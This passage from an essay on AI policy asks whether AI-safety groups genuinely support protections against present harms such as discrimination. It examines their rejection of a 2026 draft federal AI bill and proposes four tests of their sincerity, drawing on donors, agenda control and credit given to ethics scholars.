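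Safety groups faced a similar choice in 2026, when Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte presented a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Leicht, it would have created a federal version of the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI, made them easier to enforce, and strengthened the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In return, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Unlike the imaginary bill, the draft did not specifically require giving up a discrimination rule.

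Prominent safety groups rejected the draft, turning down the kind of trade that critics would expect them to accept. But one of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan that ignored the draft's safety provisions and linked the loss of state laws to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. The advertisements fit the critics' charge, because they used present harms to persuade people and did not mention the danger the group is best known for.

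Leicht, who liked the draft, argues that the groups refused for tactical reasons. They expected better terms later, and most of their allies would never have given up state laws for a narrow safety bill. If that is right, the groups stayed loyal to their partners because they needed them. But Leicht criticizes this strategy, and the groups might describe their reasons differently. Whatever the motive, the refusal was just as useful to the people whom the state laws protect.

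### Four tests of sincerity

The most direct test of the charge is whether safety advocates support measures that help only with present harms. Support for many joint proposals cannot settle this, because they serve both causes. Brauner and Chan, for example, recommend public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control over critical decisions, and more money for safety and for research on social effects. Support for a ban on police use of face recognition, or for a right to appeal automated decisions about benefits, would be better evidence.

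*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* partly answers the charge, since it would protect children and personal data, but it leaves out discrimination. A fuller answer would require a count of how each safety group lobbied on bills about present harms. The small share of safety papers that mention harm to society is no substitute, because specialists may care about a subject they leave to others.

Some individuals have a clearer record. Bengio told Democracy Now! that he had worked since 2016 on the Montreal Declaration, which concerns ethics and social injustice in AI, and had then created a human rights department at his research centre. He had also pushed for years to bring a major machine-learning conference to Africa, and had taken up the cases of African researchers whom Canada had refused visas. He said he had changed his mind about the speed of AI progress only in the few months before the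 interview, so the earlier work cannot have been a tactic to win support for his new warnings.

A second test is how much safety donors spend on projects that would be of no use to someone worried only about advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute's grants to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI do not qualify, because the association serves both fields. Coefficient Giving's programme on health and wellbeing comes closer. Future donors may disagree about such spending. Leicht reports that some employees of AI companies, who expect to become rich when their employers go public, regard job losses as the central priority because they threaten political stability. Others consider social and economic policy a distraction from technical safety.

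The record is weakest on shared control of agendas. The Future of Life Institute's staff wrote the pause letter, and the institute chose the guests for the meeting that led to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. Those guests may have shaped the text, but many organisations could only endorse it afterwards. Attack of the Fanboy, an entertainment news site, lists the Writers Guild and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association among the groups that joined. The Council of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI is a better example of shared control, because its ethics researchers help develop the association's policies.

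Advocates can also credit earlier ethics research. Petty named Gebru, Joy Buolamwini, Safiya Noble, Ruha Benjamin and Alondra Nelson among those who had worked on AI's existing harms before the public alarm of 2023. The Future of Life Institute has thanked such scholars, and many safety papers refer to AI ethics, but thanks and citations take little effort. Petty told Democracy Now! that ethics researchers had never been the ones unwilling to cooperate, and pointed out that companies had dismissed Gebru and closed their ethics departments. A record of which safety advocates objected to those actions at the time would be better evidence than a count of citations.

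### Whether ethics scholars do the same

People concerned with present harms have also used the alarm about extinction. Petty took part in a programme prompted by the extinction statement and used the time to discuss false arrests, health algorithms and the robot dogs that police in New York and Michigan were acquiring. *More evidence X-risk amplifies action against current AI* describes a group of European Parliament members who doubted the pause letter's claims about existential risk but wrote their own version of the letter, which may have sped up the EU's AI Act. They were politicians, not ethics scholars, but they used the attention to existential risk to act on other dangers.

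Neither Petty nor the parliamentarians pretended to share the safety advocates' fears, so nobody had reason to feel deceived. Safety advocates can be just as open about ranking extinction first. Before joining a campaign, an ethics scholar could ask a safety group to state publicly which protections against discrimination it would refuse to trade away. The scholar should expect the group to ask the same about protections against catastrophic risk.
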